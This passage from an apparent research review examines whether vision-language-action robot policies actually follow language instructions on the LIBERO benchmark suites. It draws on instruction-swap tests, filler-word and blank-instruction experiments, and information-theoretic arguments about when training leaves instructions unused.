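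Fei and colleagues attribute the behaviour to "fixed vision–action mappings", which could mean either a memorized trajectory or a goal fixed by the scene. The recordings are consistent with both, because nothing in the scene had moved. They also come from the Object suite, where each swap pairs a scene with an instruction that is new to that scene, so they don't show that the same policies disregard instructions on the Goal suite.

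### Stray parameters in the instructions

LIBERO-Plus also adds the settings that generated an altered episode to the end of the instruction, which affects what the benchmark's scores show about language. In one episode, the request to put the alphabet soup in the basket ends with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Users had reported this on the project's issue page and measured how much it hurt one policy's performance. Ide and colleagues found such text in 8,493 of the 10,030 episodes and ran ten policies on the same scenes with and without it.

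Removing the stray text made little difference for eight of the ten policies. Their success rates changed by at most 8.2 points on any suite, the largest change being π0's rise from 48.1% to 56.3% on Goal. The other two policies were versions of SmolVLA. The ordinary version gained between 17.7 and 40.8 points, depending on the suite. SmolVLA-LP gained between 28.4 and 51.7 points, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on LIBERO-Plus data. On Object, its success rate rose from 7.3% to 59.0%, and it went from 36.5 points behind π0 to 12.4 points ahead.

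The 1,537 episodes with rewritten instructions are the only ones without stray text. This biases the ranking of the seven changes towards Fei and colleagues' conclusion. In the "camera" and "lighting" episodes, the policy faced both an altered scene and an instruction with stray text, while in the "language" episodes only the instruction was different. Some of the loss that Fei and colleagues attribute to the scene may therefore come from the text, which would make the loss from rewriting look smaller.

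The distortion is probably modest for the policies tested. Removing the stray text improved OpenVLA-OFT by 0.5 to 4.4 points and π0 by 0.6 to 8.2. On average, new lighting and a new layout lowered scores by only about four points more than rewriting did, so a correction of this size would narrow the gap but might not close it.

### Filler words

Ide and colleagues then checked whether the stray numbers and labels themselves lowered success. They padded the cleaned instructions to their former length with harmless adverbs such as "perhaps" and "meanwhile". In a sample of 100 Object episodes, each run three times, SmolVLA-LP succeeded in 10.0% with the numbers and labels, 62.3% without them, and 11.3% with the adverbs instead. The adverbs lowered success for both SmolVLA versions on all four suites, by between 11.7 and 51.0 percentage points.

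They also added adverbs to the ordinary instructions of standard LIBERO, where nothing else about the episode was unusual. An instruction might now end with "place it in the basket instead presumably". The table gives success in per cent by the number of added words:

| Policy | Object: 0 | Object: 2 | Object: 8 | Object: 32 | Goal: 0 | Goal: 2 | Goal: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 69.0 | 37.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 77.6 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
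| SmolVLA-LP | 87.4 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 36.0 | 1.8 |
| π0 | 65.4 | 60.6 | 64.8 | 59.6 | 81.2 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| π0.5 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| X-VLA | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 98.8 | 98.2 |

All of these policies except X-VLA ran with an execution horizon of 50, which lowers their scores even when no words are added to the instruction. With a horizon of 10, π0.5 reached 99.4% on Object.

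Adding two adverbs to the instruction lowered SmolVLA-LP's score on Object by 76 points. The choice of adverbs hardly mattered, since pairs drawn at random from 200 ordinary words, including "penguin" and "volcano", lowered it by 69 points on average. The extra words didn't push the real instruction out of the input, because SmolVLA cuts off text after 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the longest of these instructions had 44. The long execution horizon doesn't explain the sensitivity either. When Ide and colleagues removed the stray parameters from a sample of LIBERO-Plus Object episodes, SmolVLA-LP gained 52 points with a horizon of 50 and 49 points with a horizon of ten.

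The claim that policies are insensitive to language is therefore wrong for SmolVLA, even on Object, where the image alone could identify the target. But this sensitivity doesn't show that SmolVLA follows instructions, because the two added words don't change the request and a policy guided by its meaning would have performed as before. Both versions can connect sentences with tasks, since they usually follow a swapped instruction on Goal when it has no added words. They seem to depend on the wording being close to the instructions used in training. The success rates don't show whether the added words made the arm go to a different object or disrupted its movements.

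A stable score is just as ambiguous. X-VLA succeeds in about 99% of Object episodes with or without 32 added words, which could mean that it ignores only the added words or that it ignores the whole instruction. On Goal, it succeeds in 98.2% of episodes with eight added words but only 9.2% with an empty instruction, so there it must be extracting the task from the instruction and ignoring the added words. That is much closer to the good command of language that Fei and colleagues considered and rejected.

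## The same swap in scenes with one task and with ten

On the Object suite, policies have put the usual item in the basket even when the instruction named another one. On Goal, policies of the same kinds score above 90%, which they could not do without using the instruction. When Xie and Alanwar ran the same test on both suites, OpenVLA-OFT followed a swapped instruction in 97% of episodes on Goal and in at most 1% on Object.

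The test's design comes from research on human perception. An experimenter gives a person two signals that disagree, such as a sight and a sound from slightly different places, and uses the person's answer to work out how much weight they gave each signal. For a robot policy, the two signals are the scene and the instruction.

### How the test worked

Each swapped episode used the initial state made for one task and the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. Xie and Alanwar gave that instruction in six forms, from the original sentence down to random letters and an empty string. In separate episodes, they paired each task with its own instruction in the same six forms.

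An episode ended when the robot completed any of the scene's tasks or ran out of time, and Xie and Alanwar recorded which task, if any, it completed.

Each of the ten tasks in Goal has nine possible swaps and five initial states, which makes 450 swapped episodes for each form of the instruction. An Object scene allows five swaps, each naming another item on the table. Spatial allows none because all ten of its tasks have the same goal, so there the policy received only the designated task's own instruction, intact or damaged.

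Xie and Alanwar ran OpenVLA-OFT for 21,350 episodes in total, using the published checkpoints for Goal, Object and Spatial, plus a fourth trained on all four suites. They then ran π0.5 for 5,400 episodes, using a public checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO.

### Obedience on Goal, indifference on Object

On Goal, both policies usually did what the swapped instruction asked, as long as it was readable. The table gives the share of swapped episodes, in per cent, in which the robot completed the instructed task:

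| Form of the instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| content words only | 74 | 82 |
| 30% of words deleted | 67 | 77 |
| random letters or empty | 10–13 | 7–12 |

With unreadable text, each policy fell back on a default task. In one swapped episode out of ten, this happened to be the task the original instruction had named, so the last row doesn't mean that the policies could still extract a little meaning from random letters.

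The middle rows are harder to interpret because some of the loss comes from instructions that no longer specify a task. Deleting 30% of the words from "put the bowl on the plate" removes about two of the six, and if one of them is "plate", nobody could tell where the bowl should go. This explanation is weaker for the content-word version, since "put bowl plate" is still clear to a person, yet OpenVLA-OFT lost 23 points.

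On Object, OpenVLA-OFT behaved in the opposite way. When the instruction named another item on the table, the robot completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the instructed task in 0% to 1%. Its behavior was the same whether the instruction was a clear sentence or random letters. The high completion rate rules out a lack of skill as the explanation, because the robot picked up the usual item and put it in the basket rather than fumbling the requested one.

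These two results come from different checkpoints, each fine-tuned on a single suite, so the Object checkpoint might never have learned to use instructions. The checkpoint trained on all four suites rules out this explanation. With the same weights, it completed the swapped task in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object, so whether it follows an instruction depends on the scene.

Xie and Alanwar also blurred the camera images on Goal. At the strongest blur, OpenVLA-OFT completed 11% of swapped tasks with the original sentence, down from 97%, and its success rate fell by the same proportion for the other forms of the instruction. The policy needs the image to carry out the task even when the sentence alone determines which task to do.

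### π0.5 is less consistent on Object

π0.5 did not ignore swapped instructions on Object, but it did not reliably follow them either. It completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The split was the same in all ten scenes, so a few odd scenes can't explain it.

Xie and Alanwar conclude that π0.5 kept giving weight to an instruction it did not need in training, and that this makes it fail 42% of its episodes when the instruction and the scene disagree. The 42% could also include episodes in which π0.5 went for the requested item but failed to grip it in an unfamiliar place. Their scoring records only completed tasks, so it doesn't distinguish failing to grip the requested item from not going for it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) scores which object the robot goes for, and finds that four models, including π0.5, went for the usual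 target in 86.5% to 98.3% of Object trials.

A long execution horizon, which lowers π0.5's scores, is a less likely cause. Ide and colleagues found that π0.5 completes 87.4% of ordinary Goal episodes at a horizon of 50, compared with 95.2% at ten. Xie and Alanwar measured 97% on swapped Goal tasks, so their copy was probably using a short horizon.

### Success without a readable instruction

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide a rough check of the pattern in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They gave three policies an empty instruction in 50 episodes per suite. With proper instructions, all three succeeded in at least 88% of episodes on each of these suites. The table shows success rates, in per cent, without a usable instruction. Xie and Alanwar's figures cover both random letters and empty strings.

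| Policy | Source | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one suite each | Xie and Alanwar | 10–13 | 61–64 | 97–100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | Xie and Alanwar | 10 | 82–86 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Grant and colleagues | 12 | 58 | 96 |
| X-VLA | Grant and colleagues | 10 | 48 | 60 |
| π0.5 | Xie and Alanwar | 7–12 | 76–79 | 62–72 |
| π0.5 | Grant and colleagues | 6 | 62 | 22 |

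The two studies' results closely match for OpenVLA-OFT and on Goal, but for π0.5 on Object, one measured 62% to 72% and the other 22%. Chance alone would not produce a gap that large with 50 episodes, so a difference in checkpoints or software settings probably explains it.

Removing the instruction doesn't affect OpenVLA-OFT on Object, but this isn't true of VLA policies in general, since X-VLA lost almost 40 points there when given an empty string. Filler words had not affected X-VLA on Object, which could mean that it ignores only the filler or that it ignores the whole sentence. The drop makes the second explanation less likely, although an empty string is also an unfamiliar input and may have disturbed the arm's movements.

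The pattern is different on Spatial, where the single-suite OpenVLA-OFT checkpoint averages 61% to 64% but nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. A policy that settles on one bowl in each arrangement, and picks the wrong one in about four arrangements out of ten, would produce this split. It isn't clear from the scores whether this happened, because Xie and Alanwar don't report which bowl the robot took.

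The 2025 paper by Fei and colleagues reported that a blank instruction seriously hurt performance only on Long. Xie and Alanwar, however, cite that paper as showing that OpenVLA-OFT lost most of its success on Goal. Their description matches their own measurements and supports the suspicion that Fei and colleagues mixed up the two suites.

### Swaps on Goal with other policies

The obedience on Goal could still be peculiar to two models, but other groups tested more. Ide and colleagues ran eight policies on all 500 standard Goal episodes. They gave each episode the instruction for the next of the ten tasks in the list, and gave the last task the first task's instruction. After every action, the simulator checked whether the robot had completed the instructed task and whether it had completed the episode's designated task.

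Three of the eight are new here. VLA-JEPA adds a learned model of how the scene will change, MolmoAct2 is meant to reason about its actions, and Evo-1 is built on a small vision-language model with about a billion parameters. All figures are per cent of episodes:

| Policy | Own instruction: designated task | Swapped: named task | Swapped: designated task | Empty: designated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
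| π0 | 81.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| SmolVLA | 77.6 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Evo-1 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| X-VLA | 97.6 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 9.2 |

In 4,000 swapped episodes, no policy completed the designated task. For six of the eight policies, the success rate on the named task was within 1.2 points of the rate with unswapped instructions. π0's rate was 5.4 points lower and SmolVLA's was 5.2 points higher. So when a policy failed a swapped task, it was probably because it also fails that task fairly often in ordinary tests, not because the scene led it to attempt something else.

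This test used only one swap per task, while Xie and Alanwar used all nine, but it covered ten times as many initial states. Jang and colleagues add two checkpoints of GR00T N1.7. Given another task's instruction, these completed the task it named in 92.0% and 96.0% of 200 episodes and the designated task in 0.5% and 0.0%. With an empty instruction and the same initial states, they completed the task named in the swap in only 3.0% and 5.0% of episodes, so the instruction must have caused the difference.

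### One behaviour, two scores

With an empty instruction, every policy in the table above scored below 10% on Goal, while OpenVLA-OFT scored close to 100% on Object. A single behavior can produce both scores, so they do not by themselves show that policies depend on language in Goal but not in Object.

Whenever its instruction is unusable, a hypothetical policy recognizes the scene and always completes the same task there. It is tested on ten tasks with 50 episodes each.

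In Goal, all 500 episodes take place in one scene. If the robot's default task there is to put the bowl on the plate, it does this in every episode, but only 50 of the episodes were designed for that task, so it scores 10%.

Object's 500 episodes are spread over ten scenes. The robot always takes the soup in the soup scene, the ketchup in the ketchup scene, and so on. Each scene has only one task, so the default task is always the designated one, and the score is 100%.

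The robot is equally competent and equally uninstructed in both suites, and its any-task completion is 100% in both. If a suite has $K$ tasks spread over $S$ scenes, with equally many episodes per task, exactly one task in each scene is the default and the score is

$$\text{designated-task success}=\frac{S}{K}$$

This score is 1/10 for Goal, 10/10 for Object, and 9/10 for Long, where Trinh and colleagues count nine scenes for ten tasks. It measures how the benchmark distributes its tasks over scenes.

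π0.5 comes close to this imaginary policy. Jang and colleagues gave it an empty instruction in 200 Goal episodes, and it completed some task in 94.0% of them but the designated task in only 9.0%. Someone who saw only the 9.0% would think that the policy had broken down without language.

### What a blank instruction cannot reveal

A policy trained without any language gets almost the same scores. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a vision-only policy trained on all four suites scored 99.6% on Object, 90.2% on Spatial and 86.0% on Long, but 9.8% on Goal. The same kind of policy trained with instructions scored 97.4% on Goal and between 92.0% and 98.8% on the other three.

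Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same with a far smaller policy of 49 million parameters. Removing its language encoder and retraining it lowered success on Goal from 95.8% to 9.2%, and by at most 11.2 points on any other suite. They explain the result with a standard identity from probability. If $o$ is what the robot senses, $a$ its action and $\kappa$ the goal, a policy without instructions can only learn

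$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{\kappa}p(a\mid o,\kappa)\,p(\kappa\mid o)$$

On Object, the scene makes one goal practically certain, so the sum reduces to the right behaviour for that goal. On Goal, each of the ten goals has a probability of about one tenth, so whichever one the policy picks is right about one time in ten. As a check, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the task from the policy's visual features. Without language, it predicted the right task from the first image in 8.6% of Goal episodes, close to the policy's 9.2% success rate.

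A second benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, has 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and each task can be identified from its scene. Removing language raised success slightly in the standard version, from 75.8% to 78.5%.

OpenVLA-OFT with a blank instruction and a policy that has never processed a word thus both score about 10% on Goal and nearly 100% on Object. Of the two, only OpenVLA-OFT follows instructions on Goal when given them. The next table compares the measured policies with two idealized ones, one that always ignores language and one that follows any readable instruction and otherwise does its default task. The "blank" columns give the success rate on the designated task, and the "swap" columns give the completion rate for the instructed task, both in per cent.

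| Policy | Goal, blank | Goal, swap | Object, blank | Object, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always ignores language | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| follows any readable instruction | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 10 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 7–12 | 97 | 62–72 | 28 |

The swap test distinguishes the two idealized policies, which a blank test can't do in either suite because their blank scores are identical. Under the swap, OpenVLA-OFT follows language on Goal and ignores it on Object, which neither idealized policy does. π0.5 also follows language on Goal, but its result on Object doesn't fit either following or ignoring language.

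### How much of "policies ignore language" remains

It is false that VLA policies in general ignore their instructions. Every checkpoint that these three groups tested with swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal followed them in at least three quarters of episodes, and most did so in more than 85%. Ordinary LIBERO averages also provide some evidence. A policy that ignored language but made no execution errors would get 10% on Goal, 90% on Long and 100% on the other two suites, an average of 75%. The vision-only policy in *LangForce* averages about 71%. Policies that average 95% or more must be using the instruction on at least some tasks.

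The results still support a narrower claim, that in a scene with only one task in training, OpenVLA-OFT does not follow a clear instruction naming a visible object, even when the same weights follow instructions in other scenes. High scores on Object, Spatial and Long are therefore weak evidence that a policy follows its user's instructions. The salad dressing demonstration and the LIBERO-Plus recordings both come from Object.

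It is less certain why the policy stops following the instruction there. Xie and Alanwar think that an instruction's influence depends on how much it adds to what the scene already shows. They acknowledge that this rests on a correlation across three suites. In their one attempt to change the training data based on this idea, they painted a coloured tag for each task into the images, but the policy did not come to rely on the tag. Another possible explanation is that the Object swaps, unlike the Goal swaps, are new pairings of instruction and scene. Separating the two explanations would require a scene with many trained tasks and an instruction for a task trained only in other scenes.

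Even on Goal, OpenVLA-OFT doesn't always follow the instruction. When the small words are missing, it completes the wrong task or no task in about a quarter of episodes.

Benchmark designers can measure in advance how much a test requires language. *RoboFollow* (2026), a benchmark in which many tasks share each scene, uses a quantity called scene entropy. If scene $s$ has $K_s$ of the $K$ tasks, and every task has equally many demonstrations, it is

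$$H_{\text{scene}}=\sum_s\frac{K_s}{K}\log_2 K_s$$

This is the average number of bits that the instruction has to supply once the scene is known. For LIBERO, the formula gives 3.3 bits for Goal, 0.2 for Long and zero for Object. It also gives zero for Spatial if each arrangement of the bowls counts as a separate scene. By this measure, Goal contains nearly all of the language that a policy needs in LIBERO's four usual suites.

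## Why training can leave the instruction unused

If the camera image already shows which task the demonstrator was doing, a policy that ignores the instruction does as well in imitation training as one that follows it. Several research groups have used information theory to make this argument and to set a limit on how much an instruction can help.

### The limit on what an instruction can add

The argument relies on the conditional entropy $H(\ell\mid o)$, the average number of bits still needed to identify the instruction $\ell$ after seeing the robot's observation $o$. It is zero if every observation in the training data comes with only one possible instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to compare the best possible imitator that has the instruction with the best possible one that doesn't.

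Suppose that a policy gives every action $a$ a probability, and that its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. The lowest average loss that any policy can reach is then the entropy of the action given the policy's inputs. This is $H(a\mid o,\ell)$ with the instruction and $H(a\mid o)$ without it. The difference is the information that the instruction gives about the action once the image is known:

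$$I(a;\ell\mid o)=H(a\mid o)-H(a\mid o,\ell)$$

This quantity is symmetric, so it also equals the information that the action gives about the instruction:

$$I(a;\ell\mid o)=H(\ell\mid o)-H(\ell\mid o,a)\ \le\ H(\ell\mid o)$$

The inequality holds because the action can't remove more uncertainty about the instruction than remains after the observation. Leaving out the instruction therefore raises the best achievable loss by at most $H(\ell\mid o)$.

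Some policies, including π0, train on a different error measure, but the conclusion for zero bits applies to them too. If each image comes with only one instruction, a network could work out the instruction from the image and make the same movements as a network that received the instruction. Its error would therefore be the same by any measure.

### Object and Goal in bits

For Object, $H(\ell\mid o)=0$, so the instruction can't lower the loss. For Goal, the uncertainty about the instruction at the first frame is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, the same as the suite's scene entropy.

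That uncertainty shrinks as the demonstration goes on. If the gripper is holding the bowl and the drawers are shut, only three tasks remain: putting the bowl on the plate, on the stove or on top of the cabinet. The remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. Once the bowl is just above the plate, the task is almost certain. The training loss averages over all frames, so in Goal the instruction lowers the loss mainly in the early frames, even though those frames decide which task the robot does. A policy could therefore have a fairly low loss and still do the wrong task most of the time.

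The calculation counts the tasks in the training data, not all the tasks a user could ask for. An Object scene has six items that the robot could put in the basket, so a user who might want any of them would have to supply $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. *When Vision Overrides Language* also distinguishes the tasks that are feasible in a scene from the subset that a policy trained on, and argues that the scene becomes associated with that subset.

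Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the instruction from a randomly chosen frame, and used it to estimate the average uncertainty about the instruction over whole recordings. For the ten Object instructions, the remaining uncertainty was $1.6\times10^{-9}$, which is effectively zero. For their own pick-and-place dataset, with 75 instructions and random layouts, it was 0.072, or about 0.1 bits if they used natural logarithms. This is surprisingly low, because each scene in that dataset contains four possible targets, so the first frame should leave about two bits. Either the arm's movement reveals the target almost immediately, or the classifier had memorized scenes from its training data and the estimate is too low.

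### What the limit leaves open

Xu and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on such data acts on the image alone, because that is the simpler solution. *LangForce* derives the same limit and makes the stronger claim that this limit prevents the model from learning any dependence on language beyond what the image already provides.

Neither conclusion follows from the limit, which covers only the pairings of image and instruction in the training data. One policy might recognize the soup scene and reach for the soup, while another looks for whatever item the instruction names. Both would make the recorded movements in every Object demonstration, so their training loss would be the same. They would differ only when someone swapped the instruction. The limit shows that training gives no reason to prefer either policy.

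Real policies differ in how much they use the instruction. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed a swapped instruction, while π0.5 sometimes did, even though the instruction adds no information in the suite's demonstrations. Something besides those demonstrations must explain the difference.

A policy also may not learn to use the instruction well even when the training data require it. Chen, Yang and colleagues added a penalty that limits how much information their small policy's visual features can carry. Success on Goal fell from 95.8% to 33.0%, even though the data still required the instruction. They attribute the fall to the penalty suppressing a mechanism that uses the instruction to select the relevant parts of the image.

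### Policies trained without instructions

*LangForce*, which proposes a method for strengthening the influence of language, begins with three experiments on how far a policy can get without any. Each trains a policy on images alone and compares it with the same design trained with instructions. The design joins a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters to an action module like the one in GR00T. The table shows success in per cent:

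| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv, 4 tasks | 55.2 | near 0 |

RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen benchmark, used here with a humanoid robot that does tabletop tasks such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. With 50 trials per task, the 3.2-point gap could be chance. The policy without instructions outscored two of the four designs that *LangForce* lists from the same software project, which scored 39.0% and 43.9% with instructions. An average score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a policy uses language.

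The LIBERO results mostly match the calculation in bits. On Long, where only two tasks share a scene, a policy without instructions should lose roughly five points, and it lost six. The Spatial result fits less well, because the policy lost 7.6 points even though the arrangement of the bowls identifies the task. This suggests that a policy doesn't always learn to use all the information in the image.

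The third experiment used training data from BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two collections of real-robot demonstrations in varied scenes. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. *LangForce* calls these values comparable and takes them as a sign that shortcuts exist even in diverse data. But the loss was about 60% higher without instructions, so the instructions did help the policy predict the recorded actions.

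The policies then ran in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training scenes. The policy trained without instructions almost never succeeded there, while the one trained with them succeeded in 55.2% of trials. *LangForce* presents the failure as the key evidence for a visual shortcut. It shows that a policy can fit its training data fairly well from images and then fail elsewhere. But it is weak evidence about policies trained normally, with instructions, since including them made a large difference here.

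### Removing language in training or at test time

A policy trained without instructions can learn to use the image instead, so its score mainly measures how well the data lets a policy succeed from images alone. Blanking the instruction at test time measures how much a policy trained with instructions depends on them, which it may do even where the image would have been enough.

The two tests can therefore give different scores on the same suite. On Object, the policy trained without language succeeded almost every time, but π0.5 lost about 30 points when its instruction was unreadable. The tasks can be done without an instruction, so π0.5 must have lost those points either because it relied on the instruction anyway or because the unfamiliar input disrupted it.

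*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a version of π0 with an added steering method, replacing every LIBERO instruction at test time with one generic command, such as "do something". The policy succeeded in 96.2% of episodes on Object, 79.0% on Spatial, 69.4% on Long and 5.4% on Goal. The suites rank in the same order as for the policy trained without language, but the score on Long is almost 17 points lower. Because the models differ, this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the unfamiliar command, but it is consistent with such a command doing more harm over a longer task.

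### Many images, few instructions

Another explanation is that the training data contains far more images than instructions, which Xu and colleagues argue leads policies to rely more on the image. Each recording has a new image and action at every time step but only one instruction for the whole trajectory. For example, the filtered Goal demonstrations that Xie and Alanwar used contain 52,042 frames from 428 recordings but only ten different instructions.

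But the imbalance can't be the whole cause. Policies fine-tuned on the Goal demonstrations follow swapped instructions almost perfectly, despite having about 5,000 frames for every distinct sentence. Object has a similar number of images per instruction, but differs from Goal in that the image predicts the instruction.

The same caution applies to a widely repeated statistic. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, write that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training datasets are linguistically unique, and present this as an explanation of why models learn to ignore language. The figure comes from an audit by Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*. They counted the distinct sentences in five robot datasets:

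| Dataset | Sentences | Distinct sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2% |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.72% |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.81% |

The share ranged from 71% to 99.8% in three datasets used to teach language models to follow instructions. It was about 80% in ALFRED, a robotics dataset with more emphasis on language.

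The low shares of distinct instructions partly reflect how researchers collect demonstrations. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks, so even if every task were worded differently, only 2% of the 6,500 instructions would be distinct. The counts for some of the other datasets seem to include the same instruction many times per recording. The count for RT-1 is 3.7 million sentences, but OpenVLA's developers trained on only 970,000 recordings in total, some of them from RT-1. This suggests that the RT-1 count includes the instruction once per time step. Counting it once per recording would give a higher share.

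Other findings from the audit are harder to attribute to repetition. RT-1 uses only 49 different words, and fewer than 1% of commands in each dataset contain a negation. Wanna and colleagues also found that certain verbs and objects nearly always go together. In RT-1, for example, the robot is often told to pick up the banana but never to move it. A policy could then ignore the verb whenever the instruction mentions a banana, for the same reason it could ignore the whole instruction in an Object scene.

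Wanna and colleagues suspect that such patterns could teach a policy to ignore commands, but they didn't test this. Their audit analysed the text without checking it against the images or actions, and they say that existing research hasn't isolated the effect of linguistic diversity on policy performance. Hou and Zhao's causal reading goes beyond what the audit found.

### A colour tag that the policy didn't learn

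If a policy's use of its instruction depends on whether the images predict the task, then making the Goal images predict the task should make a policy stop following instructions there. Xie and Alanwar tested this by painting a small coloured square in the corner of every training image from the main camera, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. A policy could then identify the task from any single frame, as it can in Object.

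They fine-tuned the original OpenVLA on these images using the OpenVLA-OFT method, and trained a control on the same demonstrations without the squares. Then they ran the swap test, giving the policy the square for one task and the instruction for another. The policy trained with squares followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the control. Removing the square, or changing it to match the instruction, changed the results by at most 5 points.

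The policy learned almost nothing from the coloured square, rather than learning both cues and giving priority to the sentence. In the episodes with unreadable instructions, the square was the only usable guide, so a policy that had learned the colours would have completed the tagged task nearly every time. The policy did so in only 7% to 8% of episodes, against 3% to 6% for the control.

Xie and Alanwar think that a policy first learns to use whichever input already fits the data. OpenVLA had already trained on many robot recordings with instructions, so it could quickly learn to tell the ten Goal tasks apart by their sentences. Training adjusts a network in response to its remaining errors, and once OpenVLA had eliminated most of them by using the sentences, few were left to make it learn the colours. In Object, they argue, the policy relies on the layout because the visual encoder already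 represents it well.

This would explain why two inputs with the same information can have very different influence. But the evidence is indirect, since it comes from the behaviour of the finished policies and not from observing which input the network learned to use first. The outcome is also hard to predict from this account. On Object, OpenVLA starts with both a trained visual encoder and a trained language model, and the account gives no way to tell which has the larger head start.

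The experiment tested only one model and one training method, 15,005 steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training for longer or changing all the weights might have given a different result. The square also covered less than 2% of the image from one of the two cameras and had no bearing on how the arm should move.

### A camera angle that some policies did learn

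Policies can learn an added visual cue under other conditions. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. At test time they swapped the angles, so the view suggested one task and the instruction named the other. They counted an episode as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. They tested seven models, each with a small, medium and large difference between the two angles.

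Shortcut use depended heavily on the model. SmolVLA took no shortcuts, while a version with PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, was the most prone to them. A version with Qwen2.5-VL also took many, although Qwen2.5-VL has the highest average score on general vision-language benchmarks of the models compared. All of these policies were trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

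Gerigk and colleagues also blocked parts of the network from using the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the planned action towards the task that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA, the instruction counteracted this in later layers. In the models that took shortcuts, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the unused instruction to the action module, which usually starts from random weights. They argue that it then drifts towards a solution based on the image alone. But Gerigk and colleagues included a SmolVLA whose action module started from random weights, and it didn't take shortcuts either. Random weights therefore don't always lead to a shortcut, though they may make one more likely in some designs.

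The camera angle and the coloured square may have given different results because they are different kinds of cue. The camera angle affects the whole image, and the network has to account for it to guide the arm to the bowl, whereas it could ignore the square and still move correctly. The two experiments also used different models and different numbers of tasks, so a direct comparison would require training one model with both cues.

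## Asking for a different object in the same scene

A tester can find out whether a policy relies on the instruction or on the scene by naming another object that the robot can see and reach. Xie and Alanwar did this on the Object suite but scored only completed tasks. Other studies also record which object the gripper approaches or touches.

### Touching the right object and finishing the task

*When Vision Overrides Language* introduced a benchmark for this purpose in February 2026 called LIBERO-CF, where CF stands for "counterfactual". It keeps LIBERO's scenes and gives them new instructions, which the robot could physically carry out but for which it had few or no demonstrations in that scene. There are 50 such tasks:

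- Spatial (15 tasks): the target is an object that used to be in the background.
- Object (10 tasks): the instruction names a different item on the table.
- Long (10 tasks): a multi-step task involves new targets.
- Out-of-distribution (15 tasks): the target is an object that never appeared in fine-tuning.

Each policy attempted every task 50 times. The "grounding rate" is the share of episodes in which the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the policy finishes the task, and the success rate is the share in which the policy finishes it. The benchmark also computes both scores for the scene's original task. The table shows averages over the four groups, in per cent. An episode can count in both "touched" columns because the gripper may touch both objects.

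| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched original object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

All four policies completed the original task far more often than the requested one. Results also varied widely between groups, which the averages don't show. X-VLA touched the requested object in about 98% of Long episodes but only 1.4% of Object episodes. π0 touched it in 70.9% of Spatial episodes and 6.0% of Object episodes. The highest rate on Object was π0.5's 11.4%.

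Comparing how often a policy touches the right object with how often it finishes the task helps distinguish a wrong choice of object from a lack of skill. In the Spatial group, π0 finished the requested task in 34.4% of episodes, about half as often as it touched the right object, so many of its failures came after it had touched that object. In the Object group, it seldom touched the right object.

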